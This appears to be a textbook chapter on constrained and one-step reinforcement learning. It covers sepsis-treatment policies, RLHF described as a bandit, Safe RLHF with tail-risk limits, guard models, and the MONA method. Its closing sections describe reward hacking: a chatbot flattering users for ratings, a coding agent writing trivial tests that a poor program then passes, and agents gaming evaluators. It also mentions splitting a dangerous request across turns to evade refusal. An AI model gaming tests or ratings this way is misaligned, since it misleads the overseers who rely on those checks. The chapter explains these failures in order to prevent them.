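E[Σ r(s_h, a_h)] subject to E[Σ c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ B,

where the sums run over all H decisions and B is the limit. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) shows how to solve this as a linear program. The unknowns are frequencies: x_h(s, a) is the probability that a patient is in state s at step h and receives action a. The program maximises Σ x_h(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

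Σ_a x_1(s, a) = μ(s),

Σ_a x_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} x_h(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

Σ x_h(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B, and x_h(s, a) ≥ 0.

μ(s) is the share of patients who start in state s. The second condition requires the number of patients in each state to equal the number who reached it after treatment at the previous step. The third is the cost limit. Everything is linear in x, so standard software can find the best frequencies. Dividing x_h(s, a) by the total for state s at step h gives the probability of choosing action a in that state. The best policy may have to randomise, as it did with the fast and gentle controllers.

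When the horizon is one, the second condition disappears and x_1(s, a) is μ(s) times the probability of choosing a in state s. The program then describes a contextual bandit with an average limit.

The limit applies to an expectation, so it can permit rare but severe harm. Suppose B is 3 litres of fluid. A policy that gives 2.5 litres to 95% of patients and 12.5 litres to 5% averages 3 litres. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that expected-cost limits may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and that authority for clinicians and limits on individual actions may be necessary. Zhao also advises against replacing a firm prohibition with a large penalty, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere.

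The designer can include the total fluid given so far in the state and remove every action that would take it above 3 litres. This works because the doctor knows how much each dose adds. The designer can't know in advance whether a patient will develop fluid in the lungs, so can only cap the probability, and in a constrained MDP that cap again applies to the average over all patients.

### Keeping a safe course open

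Now suppose the patient has already received 2.25 litres, and a collapse in blood pressure would be fatal without another dose. A fourth dose is within the limit on single doses and brings the total to exactly 3 litres, the most allowed. But if the patient's blood pressure then collapses, no safe treatment is left, because any further dose would exceed the limit on the total. Recoverability is the stricter requirement that an action counts as safe only if it leaves a safe course open.

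A designer who knows where actions can lead can find the recoverable states by elimination:

1. List every state that is acceptable in itself.
2. Remove each state in which every available action might lead off the list.
3. Repeat until the list stops shrinking.

In the example, the first pass removes the state "collapse with no allowance left". The second pass removes "3 litres given, collapse still possible", because every action there might lead to the first state. The fourth dose is unsafe because it leads to the second state.

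A contextual bandit can't run this test because it has no model of the next state. But someone with such a model could run the test in advance and restrict the bandit to the actions that pass.

A learner that doesn't yet know where actions lead has a harder task. Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them on that assumption. They instead require a high probability that the learner can return to its starting state. They prove that finding the best exploration plan under this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm searches a smaller set of plans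 that are guaranteed to meet the requirement, so it may explore less than it safely could.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, add a safety limit that the learner has to discover. Their learner enters a new state only if it has high confidence that the state is safe and that it can get there and back through safe states. They prove that, with high probability, the learner stays within the limit and explores everything it can safely reach.

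Both papers test their methods on simulated rovers exploring Martian terrain. A rover can retrace its path, but a patient can't return to the first hour of an illness, so doctors would need a different target, such as a condition from which standard care usually succeeds. Turchetta and colleagues also assume that the learner knows exactly where each action leads.

In intensive care, every course of treatment carries some risk of death, so a strict version of the requirement would rule out every action. A hospital would have to limit the probability of irreversible harm instead, and small probabilities add up. If each of 18 decisions carries a 0.5% chance of such harm, the total risk is 8.6%. Keeping the total below 1% allows only about 0.06% per decision. To be 95% confident that one kind of decision meets that standard, a hospital would need about 5,400 comparable cases with no such harm.

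### The AI Clinician

Hospitals can't experiment freely on patients with sepsis, so researchers have tried to learn treatment policies from past records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best-known attempt, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used up to 72 hours of data from each of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided the data into four-hour steps. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor to get 25 possible actions.

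The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards. The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting MDP. The discount factor was 0.99, so late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones. The model had no separate limit on fluid or side effects, so they mattered only if they affected survival.

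Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. They used weighted importance sampling, a version of the weighting described earlier for news articles, which reduces random error but introduces some bias. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

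Without discounting, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths for 10 to 15 years, so such a large improvement from adjusting two existing treatments is a reason to doubt the estimate. They also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy, but those patients may have been easier to treat. They called for prospective trials, which follow patients treated after the study begins.

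### Newer studies and the missing trial

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour time steps. Blood pressure can fall and recover within four hours, and averaging over that period can hide the change. Sun and Tang trained policies on the same patients with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The one- and two-hour policies had the best and most stable results overall, but only with one of the two training methods.

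Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions, and importance weights multiply over all of them, so Sun and Tang had to cap the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planning horizon is about 100 decisions, so moving from four-hour to one-hour steps shortens it from 400 hours to 100.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, the doctor either starts vasopressin or waits. A patient starts it only once, but the timing is still a sequential problem because the value of waiting depends on what the doctor can do later.

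The team trained its model on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
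| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeded a set level, did worse than the doctors.

However, the result was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount factor of 0.95. The data also didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by a little over 45%.

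Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit than Kalimouttou and colleagues found. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to judging such studies, cites a pooled estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It advises caution because the benefit in the Kalimouttou study was larger than expected, but adds that the right timing and choice of patients might explain some of the difference.

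Researchers have also planned tests of the AI Clinician in hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "shadow mode" study at two groups of UK hospitals, in which the doctors on duty would not see the system's recommendations. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, which would run the system in real time at patients' bedsides in four intensive care units. A copy of the register entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists it as an observational study with an estimated 64 participants and an unknown status, and says it was due to finish in June 2023. A study of that size could test whether the system works in practice but would be too small to show whether it saves lives.

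A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" a major barrier to their use and advises treating most of their outputs as hypotheses. Later that year, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* applied language models to sepsis treatment. The method gives each treatment in a fixed set an explicit probability of being chosen, so researchers can estimate the method's value from past records, but that test is still retrospective.

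### Why treatment can look harmful in the records

An MDP can represent cumulative harm, but confounding can still make its recommendations unreliable. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the data don't fully capture how sick each patient was, treatment appears to cause deaths that the illness caused.

In the following invented example, a model puts 200 patients in the same state, although half are mild cases and half are severe.

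| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong treatment | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 33 of 100 died (33%) |
| Light treatment | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) |

Strong treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But a learner that can't distinguish the groups uses only the last column, so it chooses light treatment and predicts a 20% death rate. If everyone received light treatment, 35% would die, compared with 22.5% under strong treatment. Off-policy evaluation with the same states would also wrongly predict 20%.

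Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, saw a version of this error in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no data on what happens without treatment, the algorithm estimated that a rarely tried option might be better.

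In data from 21,189 intensive-care stays, Liu and colleagues also found a bias against aggressive treatment. They traced it to states that combined patients who respond differently, as in the table. To reduce the bias, they gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome before grouping patients into 200 states. Doses then varied less within each state, which suggests the new states captured more of what doctors considered. But this method can't recover information that nobody recorded.

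The model still showed signs of a problem after the correction. Its estimates showed no significant difference in value between the doctors' policy and one that always gave no vasopressors and the least fluid. Either these treatments had achieved nothing in years of intensive care, or the model was still underestimating their benefit. It also classified 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as suboptimal with 99% confidence, a level that accounts for random variation in the data but not for confounding.

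### Few cases and many choices

Even without confounding, chance can make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose ten actions are equally effective, with a 30% death rate, and the records contain five patients for each. A given action has a 17% chance of showing no deaths, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. A learner that picks the action with the best record will therefore often pick one that was just lucky. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations offers limited protection against this error.

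The problem is worst for the sickest patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed states with a neural network and added rewards for short-term improvement. For patients with the most severe organ failure, matching the network's doses was not associated with the lowest death rate. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the network had too little data on these patients and advise against relying on it for them.

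Many newer methods rule out actions that doctors rarely take. Sun and Tang, for example, exclude any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy is below a threshold. This prevents the most extreme extrapolations, but it also keeps the learner from finding a better treatment that doctors seldom use.

The designer's choices can affect a policy as much as the data do. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with a standard clustering method, which starts from a random guess. When they repeated this with four other random starts, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases, so the advice a doctor received would usually change with the random start. With 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

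The choice of actions available to the learner has similar effects. In another test, Gottesman and colleagues trained a learner that controlled only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it ventilated patients noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

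When Liu and colleagues added a reward for each short-term fall in the predicted risk of death, the average recommended dose of fluid dropped from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours, a difference of about 0.4 litres a day. Zhao argues that if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a flaw in how they specified the problem and shouldn't simply choose one of the policies.

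Off-policy evaluation often can't settle which policy is better. Gottesman and colleagues compared several estimators on the same data. One that relied partly on a model of the patients favoured the learned policy over the doctors', but one that used no such model showed no such advantage. An estimate based entirely on the model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although the value would be only about 50 for stays of average length if no patients died.

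### What a bandit would get wrong too

Most of these problems would also affect a contextual bandit trained on the same records. Gottesman and colleagues point out that identifying every confounding factor is hard even for a single treatment decision, and harder for a sequence.

| Problem | Contextual bandit | Sequential learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients receive more treatment | Affected | Affected at every step |
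| Few records of unusual treatments | Affected | Affected more, because few patients match a whole course |
| Choice of states | Affected | Affected more, because states must also predict later states |
| Choice of reward | Affected, and needs a short-term measure for each dose | Affected, but can use survival |
| Cumulative harm | Ignored | Included, if the state records enough of the past |

A bandit's shorter horizon makes evaluation easier, but the records must still include the treatment being evaluated. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies whether experts can help by predicting the results of treatments that patients didn't receive. The safest use of these predictions was to train the reward model in a doubly robust estimate. The estimate then remains unbiased even if the experts are wrong, as long as the propensities are correct and doctors sometimes chose the treatment.

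Sequential methods have an advantage over bandits in handling confounding. If fluid given at noon raises a patient's blood pressure, the doctor may decide at four o'clock not to give a vasopressor. The blood pressure reading is then both a result of the first treatment and a reason for withholding the second. Sequential methods can separate these roles if the records contain everything that influenced the doctor. A bandit that treats each dose as a separate case cannot attribute the later change in treatment to the earlier dose.

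Randomisation avoids confounding by hidden differences between patients. It can also turn a whole course of treatment into a single decision, much as the drone's supervisor picks a controller for a whole flight. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that assigns one of two rules for starting vasopressin, at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, and compares the outcomes.

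Detecting a small reduction in deaths takes many patients. If a better rule reduced the death rate from 40% to 38%, a simple randomised trial would need about 9,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial can compare a few rules, but not the thousands that a learner considers. Past records can help researchers choose which rules to test.

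## Training language models with a whole answer as one decision

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, known as RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

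This last step can be described as a contextual bandit or an MDP. Most classical RLHF methods use the bandit description, according to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The prompt x is the context, the complete answer y is a single action, and the score r(x, y) is the reward. In the token-level MDP description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each new token is an action, so a 200-token answer is 200 decisions instead of one.

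### Why the total reward is the same

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices. The probability of an answer with T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If the only reward comes after the last token, the total reward for those T decisions is r(x, y), as in the bandit. Every policy then has the same expected reward under both descriptions, so the same policy is best in both. This holds only if later rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 200-token answer would keep 13% of its score and a 100-token answer 37%, so the model would learn to write shorter answers.

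RLHF usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, π_ref. The penalty is β × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where β sets its strength. Each model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits the penalty into a sum with one term per token. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats these terms as rewards at each token, which add up to the same total.

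### Credit, noise and limits

The descriptions differ in how easily a learner can give credit to individual tokens. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by choosing one of two methods and then carrying it out. Method A leads to the right answer 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and the model currently chooses each equally often. Its overall success rate is 50%. In one attempt it chooses A but then makes an arithmetic mistake, so it scores 0. A whole-answer learner compares this with the average of 0.5 and gives every token a credit of −0.5, including the tokens that chose the better method. A token-level learner that knows the chance of success at each point gives

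choosing method A: 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4

the mistake: 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

These also add up to −0.5, but the negative credit goes to the mistake. The whole-answer learner still learns that A is better, because choosing A earns +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 the other time, an average of +0.4. But its credit for that choice varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the token-level learner's is always +0.4. With less noise, the token-level learner needs fewer answers to learn from.

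The drawback is having to estimate the chance of success partway through an answer. This usually takes a second neural network, which can be as large as the language model, and its errors can assign credit to the wrong tokens.

Xiao and colleagues found that the first part of an answer largely determines its quality. They cut 1,000 pairs of preferred and less preferred answers at various points and had language models complete them. The gap in quality appeared early and then grew more and more slowly. They therefore trained models on pairs cut to the length of the shorter answer, which puts more weight on early tokens. This raised one model's score on one benchmark from 12.9% to 24.7%, after adjusting for answer length, but a stronger model's score on another benchmark fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

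When the whole answer is treated as one decision, a limit can reject the finished answer, while a limit on individual tokens can change the answer as the model writes it.

### "RL in Name Only?"

Many developers train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this training is really a contextual bandit problem, and point to two assumptions:

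1. The state is just the sequence of tokens so far.
2. The reward comes only at the end, and the algorithm divides it equally among the tokens.

In their view, writing tokens only assembles one action from a vast number of possible ones, and the model doesn't move through an environment that responds to it.

GRPO generates a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the credit

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

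If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty for drifting from the original model and assume that each update is small enough to avoid GRPO's cap on changes. The simplified method is close to filtered fine-tuning. The model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

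The researchers tested whether a version of filtered fine-tuning that gives correct and wrong answers equal weight performs as well as GRPO. They used GSM8K, which contains school maths problems; Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number by arithmetic; and MATH-500, which contains harder maths problems. The models tested on MATH-500 had trained only on GSM8K.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
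|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Countdown | 56.0% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 34.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% |

With about 1,000 test problems, differences of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The last two rows show larger gaps, one in each direction, so the methods perform similarly but are not interchangeable. PPO, an older algorithm that does estimate value partway through an answer, scored 81.9% and 91.8% on the first two tests. Token-level credit therefore brought no visible benefit on these fairly short problems.

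Samineni and colleagues also offer an explanation for why answers get longer during training, which DeepSeek had attributed to better reasoning. GRPO divides an answer's credit by its length. A wrong answer with a credit of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.0014 if it has 400, so long wrong answers receive a weaker correction. In their Countdown experiment, wrong answers became much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When they trained only on correct answers, neither kind grew much. This bias comes from GRPO's formula and not from treating an answer as one decision, since a plain bandit learner would not divide by length.

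A problem may still be sequential even if it fits a bandit description. One could also treat each full sequence of moves in the combination lock as a single action, but a learner that uses the separate steps finds the reward far sooner. The second assumption is a choice about the algorithm, and PPO makes a different choice for the same problem. The equivalence could also mean that filtered fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning, since raising the probability of a model's own successful answers is one of the field's oldest methods. The paper's evidence best supports the narrower claim that GRPO gains little from the sequential description on problems like these.

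### Safe RLHF

A single score for helpfulness and safety hides the trade-off between them. A detailed answer to a question about how to commit murder might be helpful to the person asking, while a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked people to judge the two qualities separately. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model C on the harm judgements. The cost model also learned from labels of each answer as safe or unsafe, so that a cost above zero means unsafe. Their ideal was a limit on every answer:

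maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and answer.

They considered this too hard to guarantee for all possible answers and replaced it with an average limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the designer sets. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the left side of the limit, where λ is a self-adjusting multiplier like the one in the controller task.

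Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means that people would prefer the final model's answers to the original's about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

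A separate experiment compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high or low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF on the two combined.

The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which classified about 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe in a test on data from all three rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that because the cost model learns partly from comparisons, it can wrongly give a safe answer a positive cost for being slightly more harmful than another safe answer. It proposes training the cost model on absolute safety labels instead, which gave about 92% agreement with human judgements, and replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

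*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that the average cost measured on a sample may be too low by chance. The method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests whether an upper confidence bound on its average cost is acceptable. If 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% upper bound is −0.1 + 1.645 × 2/√1,000 = +0.004, so the model narrowly fails a limit of zero. With the same average and standard deviation over 2,000 answers, the bound would be −0.03 and the model would pass.

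Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the approach to models that also take images as input. The ordinary multiplier could make training collapse, so they capped it. The multiplier rose quickly to the cap, later fluctuated and finally fell towards zero as unsafe answers became rarer. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. But balancing the two goals improved safety less than training for safety alone. On their own test set, another AI model judged one Safe RLHF-V model safer than the original in 58% of comparisons, against 96% for the safety-only version.

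### Meeting the average and failing on rare prompts

Suppose 999 prompts in 1,000 are ordinary and the model's answers to them have a cost of −2. The remaining prompt asks for help with a poison, and the model always gives it, at a cost of +20. The average is

0.999 × (−2) + 0.001 × 20 = −1.98,

far below a limit of zero. A model that refused the dangerous request, at a cost of −2, would average −2.00. The limit barely registers the difference, and making each ordinary answer 0.022 points safer would fully offset the poison recipe. Here cancellation happens between prompts, as it did between calm and windy days for the drone.

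Counting harmful answers instead of averaging scores would prevent safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. But if the limit were 1% harmful answers, this model would still pass, because only 0.1% of its answers are harmful. Someone who wants a poison recipe can send only dangerous prompts, and 100% of the answers that person gets will be harmful.

A common way to measure the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. In the example, the worst 1% of 1,000 answers consists of the poison recipe and nine ordinary answers. Their average cost is (20 − 18)/10 = +0.2, which breaks the limit. The average over the worst 10% is −1.78, which is within the limit. To catch a rare problem, α therefore has to be about as small as the share of answers with that problem, but a smaller α leaves fewer answers to learn from.

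### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues train on the worst-scoring part of each batch of answers. They begin with the whole batch and narrow it gradually, because a model trained only on failures from the start may never learn what a good answer looks like. In tests with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J, the method produced more positive film reviews and less toxic text than ordinary RLHF, including on the riskiest prompts.

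That method fixes the tail share during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose user can adjust it afterwards, for example to be more cautious in medical advice than in fiction. A setting that changes some of the model's internal parameters worked more reliably than writing the desired caution into the prompt. However, their objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts:

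E_x[CVaR_α of the score, over answers to x].

This targets a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer to an ordinary question. It helps much less with the poison example, where the model fails every time on one prompt in 1,000, because that prompt still counts for only a thousandth of the average.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the original model's. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's answers by cost and compares those at the same rank, such as the worst 1% from each model. It requires the improvements to add up to a set amount, and a designer can give more weight to the worst ranks.

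The trained model has 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the cost model rated answers to BeaverTails prompts safe. It also shows comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, in which a different AI model judged which answer was less harmful.

| Training | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
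| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Comparing distributions had no clear benefit by itself. The gains came from emphasising the worst answers, and they were small compared with the gain from Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's advantage on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between its three training runs, and its answers were less helpful than Safe RLHF's.

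The limit in RAD also has a gap, because it counts improvements without subtracting the ranks where the new model is worse. With equal weights, a model could satisfy the limit if 99% of its answers became much safer while the worst 1% became much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training.

### Applying the limit while the model writes

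All of these methods change the model during training. A developer can also check finished answers before users see them. Ji and colleagues built a guard model that rejects unsafe answers and has the language model generate new ones. With up to five rounds, this made the models they tested 40.9% safer on average.

On one test set, the guard caught 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly rejected 20% of safe ones. Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful. If the system generates answers until the guard accepts one, 14% of accepted answers will be harmful, since 0.13/(0.13 + 0.80) = 0.14. If all of the model's answers to that prompt are harmful, there is a 50% chance that at least one of five will get past the guard. Both figures assume that the guard's errors are independent. The system should therefore refuse after a few rejections instead of generating answers indefinitely.

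*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents a method that intervenes earlier, using the token-level description with limits on cost. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. From examples labelled safe and unsafe, the method learns a set of linear inequalities that define a safe region for those numbers. Before each new token, it checks whether the numbers are inside the region. If they aren't, it moves them towards a nearby point inside, and the model continues from there. The model's weights don't change.

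The tests covered three models and nine ways of tricking a model into harmful answers. The method reduced the success of these attacks more than most of the alternatives did, and the models kept their accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The method was trained on examples of the three most effective attacks, so the other six tested whether it generalised. As a classifier, the safe region was right only 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. It also judges the text so far without predicting how the answer will continue, so it works more like a per-round limit than a plan for the whole answer.

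*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the original model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

### Conversations and tools

The one-step description holds only if the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In a conversation, each answer affects what the user writes next. Suppose that answering a vague request immediately meets the user's need 60% of the time, while asking a question first raises this to 90%. A rater who scores each message separately may give the question a low score because it solves nothing yet. A model trained on those scores learns to answer immediately, even though asking first leads to a better result.

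Harm can build up over a conversation, as fluid does in a sepsis patient. A user can split a dangerous request into five questions whose answers each look harmless. If the prompt includes the earlier conversation, the model can recognise the combination and refuse the last question, but by then it has answered the other four. A learner that accounted for later turns could detect at the second or third question that its answer would contribute to a dangerous result.

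Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations and suggest extending it to longer ones. The language-model tests described here also score answers one at a time, so they don't measure harm that builds up over several turns.

Some evidence comes from simulated robots, where one episode contains many linked actions. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) finds that when training limits the average cost of an episode, a policy can meet the limit while a small share of episodes far exceeds it. In four walking and running tasks, safe episodes were common and also earned high rewards, so training could limit the highest-cost episodes without giving up much reward. In four navigation tasks, safe episodes either achieved little or were too rare. A language agent might face a similar obstacle if its only safe runs are those in which it refuses the task.

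Tool use breaks the one-step description more completely. When a model runs a command or searches the web, a result it didn't choose becomes part of the text. The state is no longer just a sequence of the model's own tokens, so the first of Samineni and colleagues' assumptions fails. A developer can still score a whole run and divide the credit equally, but if one of 30 commands is a serious mistake, the other 29 get the same blame.

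The timing of safety checks also matters more for agents. A developer can discard a harmful answer before anyone reads it, but can't always restore a database that an agent has deleted, so checks have to come before each command. Small risks also add up over a long run, as they do in intensive care. Some designers train agents to consider only one step as a safety measure, but the effects of each command still carry over to the next step.

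## Restricting an AI agent to one-step optimisation as a safety measure

In the earlier cases, designers used a one-step objective because each decision stood alone, or because they had too little data to plan further ahead. A one-step objective can also be a safety measure in a sequential problem. An agent that plans over many steps may find a plan that scores well but that its designers would reject. Training that optimises only the current step doesn't reward the agent for finding such plans.

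Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write tests that are too easy, then write a poor program that passes them.

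Multi-step hacks can be harder to detect because the first action may look harmless and can weaken the checks on later ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes AI agents that game their evaluators over several steps. It attributes part of the problem to rewards that depend only on the final result and leave the intermediate steps unconstrained.

### Approval in place of planning

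MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each state s_i, the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …],

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards it can expect later. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a score from an overseer, so the agent maximises

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).

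Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another AI system. It may predict effects far ahead, but it must not base its score on what the action actually led to.

The penalty on prompts in Oralytics also stands in for later effects, but MONA's designers use approval because they don't trust the plans an agent might learn from later rewards.

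Suppose a coding agent writes tests, then writes a program that earns a score for passing them. The numbers below are invented.

| First action | Approval of the tests | Score of the program | Total | Real tasks the program solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares total rewards, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. At the first step, MONA compares only the rewards for that step, 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. At the second step, it learns to write the best program it can for those tests.

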